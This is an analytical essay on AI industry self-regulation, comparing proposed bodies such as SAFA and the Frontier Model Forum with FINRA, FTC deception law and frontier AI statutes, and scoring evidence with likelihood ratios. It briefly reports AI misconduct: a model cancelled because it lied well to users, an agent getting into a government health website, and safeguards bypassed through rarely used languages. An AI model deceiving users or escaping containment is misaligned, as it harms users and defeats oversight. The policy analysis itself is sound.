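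The timing of access also matters. Fladgate reported that in September OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding contract to test each other's commercially available models. Any customer can already use those models, so neither company would learn much about the other's plans. Musk suggested that competitors test one another's models before release. This could catch more problems before the models reach the public, but every tester would also learn what a competitor was about to launch and roughly when. An outside evaluator could run the same tests without revealing this to competitors.

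### Cartel and capture

Critics accuse the laboratories of forming a cartel, a group of companies that agree not to compete, and of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the government's rules to suit itself. A company could do either while sincerely worrying about safety.

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, makes the cartel charge most forcefully. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he recalls that in 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave three credit-rating firms official status without publishing criteria for anyone else to qualify. The companies whose debt these firms rated also paid them. After 25 years there were still only three firms with that status, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. SAFA's plan to certify auditors could go wrong in the same way if it approved a few firms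 and left the criteria vague. Publishing the criteria and hearing appeals from rejected firms would address much of this objection.

The usual reply is that a slowdown would hurt the leaders and help companies like Cohere. The Code reproduced an X post that makes this argument on Anthropic's behalf, saying that Anthropic would prefer to slow only the most capable models so that smaller companies could catch up. The reply is good, within limits, because an ordinary cartel works badly if outsiders can expand while its members hold back.

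It doesn't deal with competition among the leaders. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give them time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Companies would find that attractive for safety reasons, but an antitrust lawyer would notice that it also protects each company's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. Even if the leaders lost ground to smaller companies, they would face less competition from each other.

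In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said harmed start-ups, according to 404 Media. Amodei replied that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but had supported SB 53, a California law, because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most start-ups escape those duties, which makes it less likely that Anthropic backed the law to hurt them.

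AI Central describes a less obvious kind of capture. The White House Accord asks for safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, which the large laboratories already have. If Congress later copied the Accord into law, those companies would comply on the first day, while smaller developers would have to build all of it. Whether this would amount to capture depends mostly on whom the law covers. Few small developers would pay those costs under a threshold like California's, but a law that covered everyone who publishes a model would support the accusation of capture.

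### How FINRA works

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, avoids many of these problems because federal law stands behind it. It is a private non-profit organisation, and it works roughly like this:

1. A brokerage firm has to join. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for general brokers. In 2024 it had about 3,200 member firms, with more than 600,000 registered brokers.
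2. FINRA drafts a rule and files it with the SEC. The SEC publishes the draft, takes comments from the public and then approves or rejects it, though some routine changes take effect immediately.
3. FINRA's staff examine each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand records and testimony, and FINRA can ban a broker who refuses.
4. If the staff find a violation, FINRA can fine or suspend the firm or expel it altogether. It can also ban individuals from working for any member, which ends most careers in the business.
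5. The firm or broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

In 2021 FINRA ordered the share-trading company Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers, the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed. In March 2025 it fined two Robinhood companies another $26 million and ordered $3.75 million in compensation. Robinhood couldn't resign from FINRA to avoid paying without giving up its brokerage business.

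A voluntary AI body would lack most of this.

| FINRA | A voluntary AI body |
|---|---|
| A firm that leaves can't trade for the public | A developer that leaves can release the same model |
| The SEC reviews the rules | The members approve their own rules |
| Staff can demand records and testimony | Staff see what members have agreed by contract to show |
| A ban applies across the industry | An expelled member keeps its customers |
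| A federal agency and the courts hear appeals | The members decide who hears appeals |

The SEC's supervision also helps protect self-regulators from antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange's members to fix their commissions, normally an antitrust violation, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of those rates. By going ahead without federal oversight, SAFA's founders lost the best legal argument for copying FINRA's rules and penalties.

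Congress can't give a private body such powers without government oversight. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a member firm, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional to let a private organisation put a firm out of business without government review. A law that gave SAFA power over developers would need to have a government agency review SAFA's most serious decisions. The agency would need staff who understood frontier models, or it would approve whatever SAFA sent it.

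Critics have long said that FINRA lets too many brokers with bad records keep working. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's data on brokers and financial advisers for *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). They found that about 7% had a record of misconduct, and that these were roughly five times as likely as the average adviser to commit more. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year. The study can't show how many advisers behaved well because they feared FINRA, but it does show that FINRA's disciplinary system left many repeat offenders in business.

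FINRA also missed some large frauds. Allen Stanford, a Texan financier, sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a bank in Antigua. FINRA's own review committee found that staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. They did little, partly because they were unsure whether the certificates fell within their authority. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if its rules covered only released models and the trouble started during internal testing, as it did in several of the 2026 incidents.

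### Broken promises and deception

A company's voluntary promise can become enforceable without any new AI law. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decisions. If a developer tells hospitals that an outside auditor checks every model, and no auditor does, the FTC could act even though nobody required the audits.

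In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking cookies. One of the charges was that it had falsely claimed to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry association. The FTC could fine Google because an earlier settlement prohibited the company from making false claims about privacy. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so the first case tends to end in an order, and the company pays a fine if it breaks the order.

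An association can also face legal action if it fails to carry out the checks it promises. TRUSTe sold seals that told internet users a website met its privacy standards, and promised to recheck every site each year. The FTC found more than 1,000 cases in which it hadn't done so, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 in a settlement announced in 2014. If SAFA certifies auditors and then stops checking them, it could face a similar claim.

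According to AI Central, the FTC disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they contain their agents and what they disclose about incidents. It also planned to demand information from METR. The FTC can compel executives to testify, so the investigation could produce evidence that no voluntary evaluator can obtain. But staff may be less candid with evaluators if they expect a regulator to read the notes.

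Deception law applies only when a company has made a promise specific enough to be false. A company takes a risk if it publishes "We test every model for 20 days" and doesn't do so, but "developers should test appropriately" is safe. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a company to promise less, or to withdraw a pledge before breaking it. California's SB 53 partly solves this by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, though they can still write an undemanding one. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

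### Laws on frontier AI

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with €50 billion in revenue the maximum is €1.5 billion, which is enough to make compliance worthwhile even if it causes a costly delay, provided the Commission has a decent chance of noticing a breach.

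The Act still leaves room for voluntary standards. Independent experts wrote a code of practice with comments from developers, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the law. A company that chooses not to sign, as Meta did, has to show this in some other way. A company gains less by refusing to sign than by leaving an ordinary association, because its legal duties still apply.

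Australia plans to create a new regulator. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI companies operating in the country, on the same day that it published recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

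- keep security controls in place throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond as standards and rules change.

The regulator would enforce these with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. By the terms used for industry bodies, this is an announced regulator. The government had published no draft law, start date or fines, and hadn't said which companies would count as frontier developers. It also hadn't decided how evaluators would see enough of a model without exposing trade secrets, or whether it could punish a company using information from the company's own incident report. That last decision could determine how much companies tell the regulator, as it did for pilots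 in US aviation.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The proposed FRONTIER Act includes a provision on independent verification, which would give outside checks a legal basis. This could support a body like SAFA if the government accepted SAFA-certified auditors. If a public agency chose the auditors instead, SAFA would have much less to do. Having the agency choose would probably work better, as the pollution audits in Gujarat suggest, but it would have to find qualified auditors, and most of the few who exist already work with the laboratories.

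In Congress, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another approach in September, a bill that would require safeguards from developers of advanced AI and give the federal government a role in testing. OpenAI said it was open to their proposal and supported a separate framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to Asianet Newsable.

### Whether self-regulation keeps the law away

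People often suspect that companies set up industry bodies to avoid stricter rules. A new association with a respectable board gives busy legislators a reason to deal with something else. If this were the only motive in AI, we would expect the laboratories to tell Congress that their voluntary work is enough.

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter rules on advanced AI, Grande (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. They cited their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing or release of models that hadn't met their safety standards. Two months earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was good at lying to users.

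*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a frontier AI law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human involvement), and slower frontier development. Anthropic has voluntarily begun following some of these measures. Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), so his position isn't just a reaction to the summer's bad publicity.

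He has also explained why he wants both voluntary standards and a law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take a long time to pass, so companies should work together in the meantime. But he thinks regulation is the most effective way to slow frontier AI development because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. This fits the incentive condition, because a company loses less by waiting if the law also holds back its competitors.

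These calls are good evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion, but the companies risk little by making them while Congress seems unlikely to act. The same companies signed the White House Accord, which asked for less than any of them had publicly demanded, as AI Central notes. They may have wanted a stricter text and failed to get it, since Mark Zuckerberg wrote the draft, or they may have been happy to sign something easy. Their public statements can't show which, but their lobbying on a particular bill would be better evidence, especially on its penalties, who chooses the auditors, and whether it would override stricter state laws.

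The laboratories also disagree among themselves. Zuckerberg argues that companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposes new AI regulation. A voluntary scheme that includes their companies could delay a law, even if Amodei hopes it won't. An official who wants to avoid regulating can point to the six signatures and say the industry has dealt with the problem.

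Critics of self-regulation don't all want the same alternative. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez told a Toronto investment summit that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation. But Trump also dismissed the warnings that led to the calls for regulation. If the government rejects both an industry body and a binding law, each company keeps making its own decisions.

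Voluntary access can also end at any time. Anthropic had regularly given Britain's AI Security Institute early access to its models, but in September 2026 it decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, Fladgate reported. Anthropic's chief executive had been asking governments to make testing compulsory, but the institute had no legal power to require it.

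## How to tell a working body from an announced one

A voluntary body can also stop working without anyone announcing it, and its website may look the same afterwards. No law requires an AI association to report what it does, so outsiders must piece that together from available evidence. They usually find the weakest evidence first, because founders can produce it before the body has done anything.

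### Nine kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

1. Statements of intent appear in press releases, interviews and news stories with unnamed sources. They prove that somebody has a plan and wants people to know about it. They mislead mostly through changes of tense, since "will certify auditors" easily becomes "certifies auditors" after a few websites have summarised the story.
2. Legal registration proves that a body exists and when it began. In the United States you can look it up in the business register of the state where the founders incorporated the body. Delaware, where the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is incorporated, lets anyone search by name for free. Registering costs little, though, and a registered body may have no office or employees.
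3. Accounts and staff lists prove that somebody pays people to do some kind of work. Tax returns are the best place to look, and some associations post their own details, as Frontier Model Forum does on its governance and funding pages. Returns come late. If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) started in January 2027 and kept its accounts by calendar year, its first return would be due in May 2028, and it could ask for six more months. Accounts can also understate a body's work, because much of it may be done by people on the member companies' payrolls.
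4. Published rules should be on the body's own website. Look for a version number, a date and the word "shall". They prove that somebody settled on a wording, but a text that looks like a rule may only describe what companies already do.
5. Named members who have accepted the rules are better evidence than the rules alone. Look for a signed agreement or the terms of membership, and check that each company confirms it on its own site. A list of members doesn't show that any of them accepted an obligation. Signatures don't show much either if the text asks for little, as with the White House Accord.
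6. Records of checks include inspection reports, test logs and lists of approved products, such as the one C2PA keeps. They prove that somebody looked. You also need to know who looked, what they could see and how many companies failed. If nobody has ever failed, the members may all be excellent, or the check may be too easy.
7. Adverse findings name a member and explain what it did wrong. The body may publish them itself, or they may come out in court records and regulators' files. They count for a lot because the body has embarrassed a company that pays its bills. A weak body can still look tough by criticising its smallest member for a late form, and a strong one may keep its findings private, as INPO does in the nuclear industry.
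8. Sanctions prove that the body can make a member pay for a breach. FINRA puts brokers' disciplinary records in a free public database called BrokerCheck, and a company with public shareholders may have to tell them about a large fine. Compare the penalty with what the member gained.
9. Changes in members' conduct, confirmed by outsiders, are the strongest evidence because they are what the body is for. Look in academic studies, government statistics and accident records, preferably ones that compare members with similar companies outside. Even these can mislead if the companies that joined were already improving faster than the rest.

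The last kind can overturn all the others. Responsible Care had money, staff, detailed codes and signed annual reports, yet its members cut pollution more slowly than non-members.

The order isn't strict. A thorough audit report that names no offender can be worth more than a token fine.

### How much the evidence should change your mind

Founders issue a press release whether or not their body will ever do anything, so the release is little evidence that the body works. A published finding against a paying member is strong evidence, because a body that doesn't oversee its members would rarely publish one.

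Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio. You take the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true and divide it by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. You then multiply the odds you gave the claim beforehand by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose founders propose 1,000 self-regulatory bodies and 100 of them end up working, meaning they detect and punish most serious breaches. Before seeing any evidence, you would give a new body a 10% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9. The numbers in this example are invented to show the method, and nobody has measured the real ones.

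| Evidence | Probability if the body works | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it works, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Legal registration | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Published rules | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Records of checks | 80% | 8% | 10 | 53% |
| Published finding against a paying member | 50% | 1% | 50 | 85% |

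You can check the first and last rows by counting. Of the 100 working bodies, 95 issue a press release, and so do 810 of the 900 non-working ones. That makes 905 bodies with a press release, of which 95, or 10.5%, work. Fifty working bodies and nine non-working ones publish a finding against a member, so 50 of those 59, or about 85%, work.

The result depends heavily on how often an idle body would produce the same evidence. If 5% of idle bodies publish a finding for show, instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio falls from 50 to 10 and the chance that the body is working falls from 85% to 53%. A finding against Google for skipping a test would be much stronger evidence than one against a tiny member for missing a meeting, because an idle body would be less likely to publish it.

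Each row starts again from 10%. Multiplying all five ratios together would overstate the evidence, because a body that keeps records of its checks has nearly always registered and written some rules already. News reports can overlap in the same way. Ten reports with a ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 1,024 if they were independent, but if all ten repeat one original article, the combined ratio should be little more than 2.

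A lack of published findings is also evidence. In this example, a working body has a 50% chance of publishing nothing over several years, compared with 99% for a merely announced one. Dividing 50% by 99% gives a ratio of about 0.5, which lowers the chance that a silent body is working from 10% to about 5%. Silence from a three-month-old body is almost no evidence, because even a working one wouldn't have finished an investigation yet.

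### A launch that nobody has confirmed

The better sources on SAFA, the joint standards body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, describe only a plan. But in October 2026 a page on a news aggregator, a site that collects and rewrites other outlets' stories, reported that the three companies had formally launched SAFA and that it had published test protocols. If that report were true, SAFA would already have published rules, the fourth kind of evidence.

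The quickest check is to look for the protocols. A published protocol has a title, a date and a download page that an accurate report could link to. SAFA doesn't seem to have a public charter, website or protocol.

The next place to look is the founders' own announcements, since all three companies have large press offices and would want credit for a launch. The closest thing to a first-hand statement is OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September, reported by The Straits Times, that the companies were working to create a standards body.

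Tracing news stories back to their original source also helps. ETV Bharat and Stan both relied on The Information for SAFA's timetable, so the three articles are really one source. A launch in October would have come a couple of months before the founders' own target, when they had only just begun approaching people to run the body.

Later coverage should mention a launch if there was one. On 2 December an Axios article, reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reviewed the 11 weeks since Dario Amodei's first essay. It covered the White House Accord and the laboratories' latest proposals, and found no new laws and "no real enforcement". It didn't mention a new standards body, which would be an odd omission if one had launched. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quoted parts of the White House's 3 December statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).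 Those parts refer to each company's internal standards, not to a shared protocol.

A reader could also search the state business registers. A match would prove that the founders had registered something, but finding none would prove very little, since SAFA's name is tentative and the founders could incorporate it in any state or abroad.

The October report is therefore unconfirmed and probably wrong. The September articles described standards that SAFA planned to set for testing models, and most likely someone summarising them reported the plan as already carried out. Such mistakes are common, but it would be very strange for three of the world's best-known companies to launch a regulator without announcing it. A link to an actual protocol would be enough to reverse this judgement.

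### The commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance

China's AI Industry Alliance offers a harder test, because it has published promises, named the companies that made them and followed up. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They were Alibaba, Baidu, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), Megvii, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Ant Group, 360, SenseTime, MiniMax, Tencent, and the AI arm of China Telecom together with China Mobile. That covers most of the country's leading developers. Each company made six commitments:

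1. Organisation: name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team, define realistic risk baselines, take suitable precautions when releasing open-source models, and manage risks throughout development and use.
2. Testing: have experts attack models in search of weaknesses before releasing or updating them. For large models, the priorities are understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law.
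3. Data: detect and deal with poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, restrict access to it, and prevent models from revealing business secrets or users' private information.
4. Infrastructure: monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, test it regularly for ways to break in, report the weaknesses, and prepare an emergency response with clear responsibilities.
5. Transparency: disclose safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where it is suitable, what its limits are and what risks it carries.
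6. Research: study the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, including bias and uncontrollable behaviour, share the results, and develop AI that helps with society's most pressing problems.

Some of the commitments are specific enough that a company could clearly break them. A company breaks the first if it has nobody in charge of safety, and the second if it releases a model without first testing it with attacks. But the text sets no minimum amount of testing, and each company defines its own risk baselines, so a company could comply with a single afternoon of work.

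Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the Chinese commitments closely resemble those that AI developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the Seoul text puts more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds. Concordia AI also pointed out that the Chinese commitments had no binding enforcement, but took the follow-up as a sign that the organisers were serious.

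The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state research institute that provides the Alliance's secretariat, followed up by asking the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used in safety evaluations. In July, at the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it opened a public website that listed five more signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE), bringing the total to 22.

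According to CAICT's January report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), 18 companies disclosed what they had done, and the site presents 43 typical practices. These cover safety team structure, risk baselines, methods of attacking models and emergency response. If all 18 were signatories, four other signatories had disclosed nothing.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) described the disclosures as brief, fairly generic summaries of common practices, with no detailed insight into individual companies. They show that Chinese developers test their models with attacks before release, but not how thoroughly Huawei or DeepSeek did so.

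The organisers also revised the text in July 2025. The new version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), came from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. It kept the first five commitments almost unchanged. The sixth gained a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, but lost its references to agents and robots. The omission of agents was unlucky, since they caused most of the trouble in the summer of 2026. A seventh commitment covers international exchanges on safety, public education and training.

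The absence of DeepSeek's name from this second round is poor evidence that the company withdrew. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent", but the published framework names no company signatories, and Concordia AI counted the five new companies in addition to the original 17, which included DeepSeek.

AI Frontiers was right on the more important point, that compliance is the real test. It found that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. When the Alliance's framework came out, CAICT promised to verify the disclosures with tests. In January 2026 it still described this as future work, suggesting that it could be done through trials in controlled settings and cooperation with third parties.

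The Alliance does test models. CAICT and more than 30 other organisations built a safety benchmark with over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. CAICT also reported that, in its own tests, language models made things up in more than 10% of their output, and models that also handle images and sound did so in more than 30%. The report doesn't attribute these unflattering results to any company, so no member has to answer for them.

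Even if outsiders found that the signatories had become more careful, it would be hard to tell whether the Alliance was the reason. Chinese rules already require companies to complete a safety assessment and register with the authorities before launching many generative AI services. A signatory might test a model because it had promised to, or because it couldn't legally launch the model otherwise.

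### Five bodies, function by function

The table applies the same test to five bodies. "Not done" means there is good reason to think the body hasn't performed the function, for example because it has said so, or because the act would be public and nobody can find it. "No public evidence" means the body may have performed the function privately. "Open" means the question needs a proper search before anyone chooses either label.

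| Function | FMF | SAFA | MLCommons | Partnership on AI | China's AI Industry Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists, with money and staff | Yes | No public evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, through CAICT |
| Writes shared standards | Yes, as guidance | No public evidence | Yes, as benchmarks | Yes, as recommendations | Yes, as commitments |
| Has named companies that accepted obligations | Yes, on how to share information | No public evidence | Open | Yes, for one framework | Yes, 22 companies |
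| Circulates information about threats | Yes | No public evidence | Open | Open | Partly, through a CAICT database |
| Checks whether members do what they promised | Not done | Not done | Not done, but it tests products | Open | Not done by January 2026 |
| Publishes findings against named companies | Not done | Not done | Yes, as grades for chatbots | Open | No public evidence |
| Punishes breaches | No expulsions by June 2026; no public evidence of lesser penalties | Not done | Not done; no rule requires a good grade | Open | No public evidence |
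| Has changed members' conduct, according to outsiders | No public evidence | Not done | Open | One former member saw no change by 2020 | No public evidence |

The FMF's record on disciplining members shows why the two labels should be kept separate. Outsiders can rule out an expulsion before June 2026, but they can't rule out a private warning. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that "the FMF has never disciplined a member."

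MLCommons goes further down the table than the others in one respect, since anyone can look up a chatbot's AILuminate grade. But the grade describes the product, and MLCommons doesn't check whether the developer followed its own safety procedures. The Alliance has the longest list of companies with published promises. The FMF has better evidence of a working exchange, because press reports back up its own account. CAICT has built a database of AI vulnerabilities that outside researchers can contribute to, but it complained in its January report that risk information remained scattered among companies and that the industry had no shared platform for it.

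The Partnership on AI's one framework, published in 2023, covers AI-made pictures, sound and video. Supporters such as OpenAI and TikTok agreed to write case studies of how they applied it. A company's case study about itself is better than nothing, since a false one could embarrass it later, but it isn't a check on the company.

If SAFA registered, published a charter and named its members in January, it would fill the top rows of the table in a week. The lower rows would take much longer, because SAFA would first have to examine a member and find something wrong.

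### Work that has to stay secret

Defenders of a confidential body can object that this test is unfair. The FMF can't publish a jailbreak that still works, and its members won't report their failures if competitors' sales teams can read about them. The FMF's *Progress Update* explains that some of its material is too sensitive to release, and the FMF also has to consider trade secrets and antitrust law. These are good reasons not to publish, so the FMF's silence is weaker evidence than an ordinary regulator's would be. If hardly any confidential bodies publish findings, whether they work or not, a lack of findings is little evidence either way.

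However, these reasons apply to the contents of the notices, and a body can release a lot about its work without the contents.

The simplest figures to publish are yearly counts of notices and of the safeguards that changed because of them. A detailed breakdown might identify the sender in a group of six, so the FMF should avoid monthly figures. It could give a range, such as 20 to 50, if the exact number is sensitive.

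Response times are harder to inflate than a count of notices. The body could report the typical number of days between a member's notice and the first fix at another company. If fixes regularly took two months, an attacker might learn something from that figure, but the public would too, and the body would have a strong reason to shorten the delay before publishing.

A body can also describe old cases without names, as in this invented example: "A member found that questions in a rarely used language got past its safeguards on biology. Two other members had the same flaw, and both fixed it within nine days." The account leaves out the language, the prompt, the models, the companies and any release plans. By the time it appears, the flaw is gone. Some cases would still be too dangerous or too easy to recognise, and the body could withhold those and publish the number withheld.

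The most convincing option is an outside attestation, in which somebody independent reads the secret records and signs a public statement about them. Accountants already do this for companies that store other people's data, and issue two kinds of report. A Type 1 report covers whether the company had suitable controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, usually several months. For an information exchange, a Type 1 report would confirm that the FMF had a procedure for passing on warnings. A body that wants to reassure people with little effort will prefer this kind, but only a Type 2 report would confirm that members had used the procedure and that the warnings had arrived on time.

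To judge an attestation, a reader needs to know who chose the outside examiner, who paid, whether the examiner could pick which records to read, and whether the body could edit the statement. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that the body shouldn't choose its own examiner. The body also shouldn't be able to alter its records before the visit without being detected. It could publish a daily hash of the log, the kind of code C2PA uses for pictures, which reveals nothing about the notices but lets the examiner detect any later change.

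Outsiders can check two plans the FMF announced in February 2026. It aimed to share more about its resources on "dual-use" prompts later that year, and it planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership. Outsiders can see whether the resources appeared, and another developer could confirm that it had joined the trial. Neither check requires access to confidential notices.

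Once safe options like these exist, a body's silence is again evidence that it is idle. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of working confidential bodies and 20% of idle ones would publish an attested yearly count within three years. Then 40% of working bodies and 80% of idle ones would not have published one by that point, so the lack of a count halves the odds that a body works.
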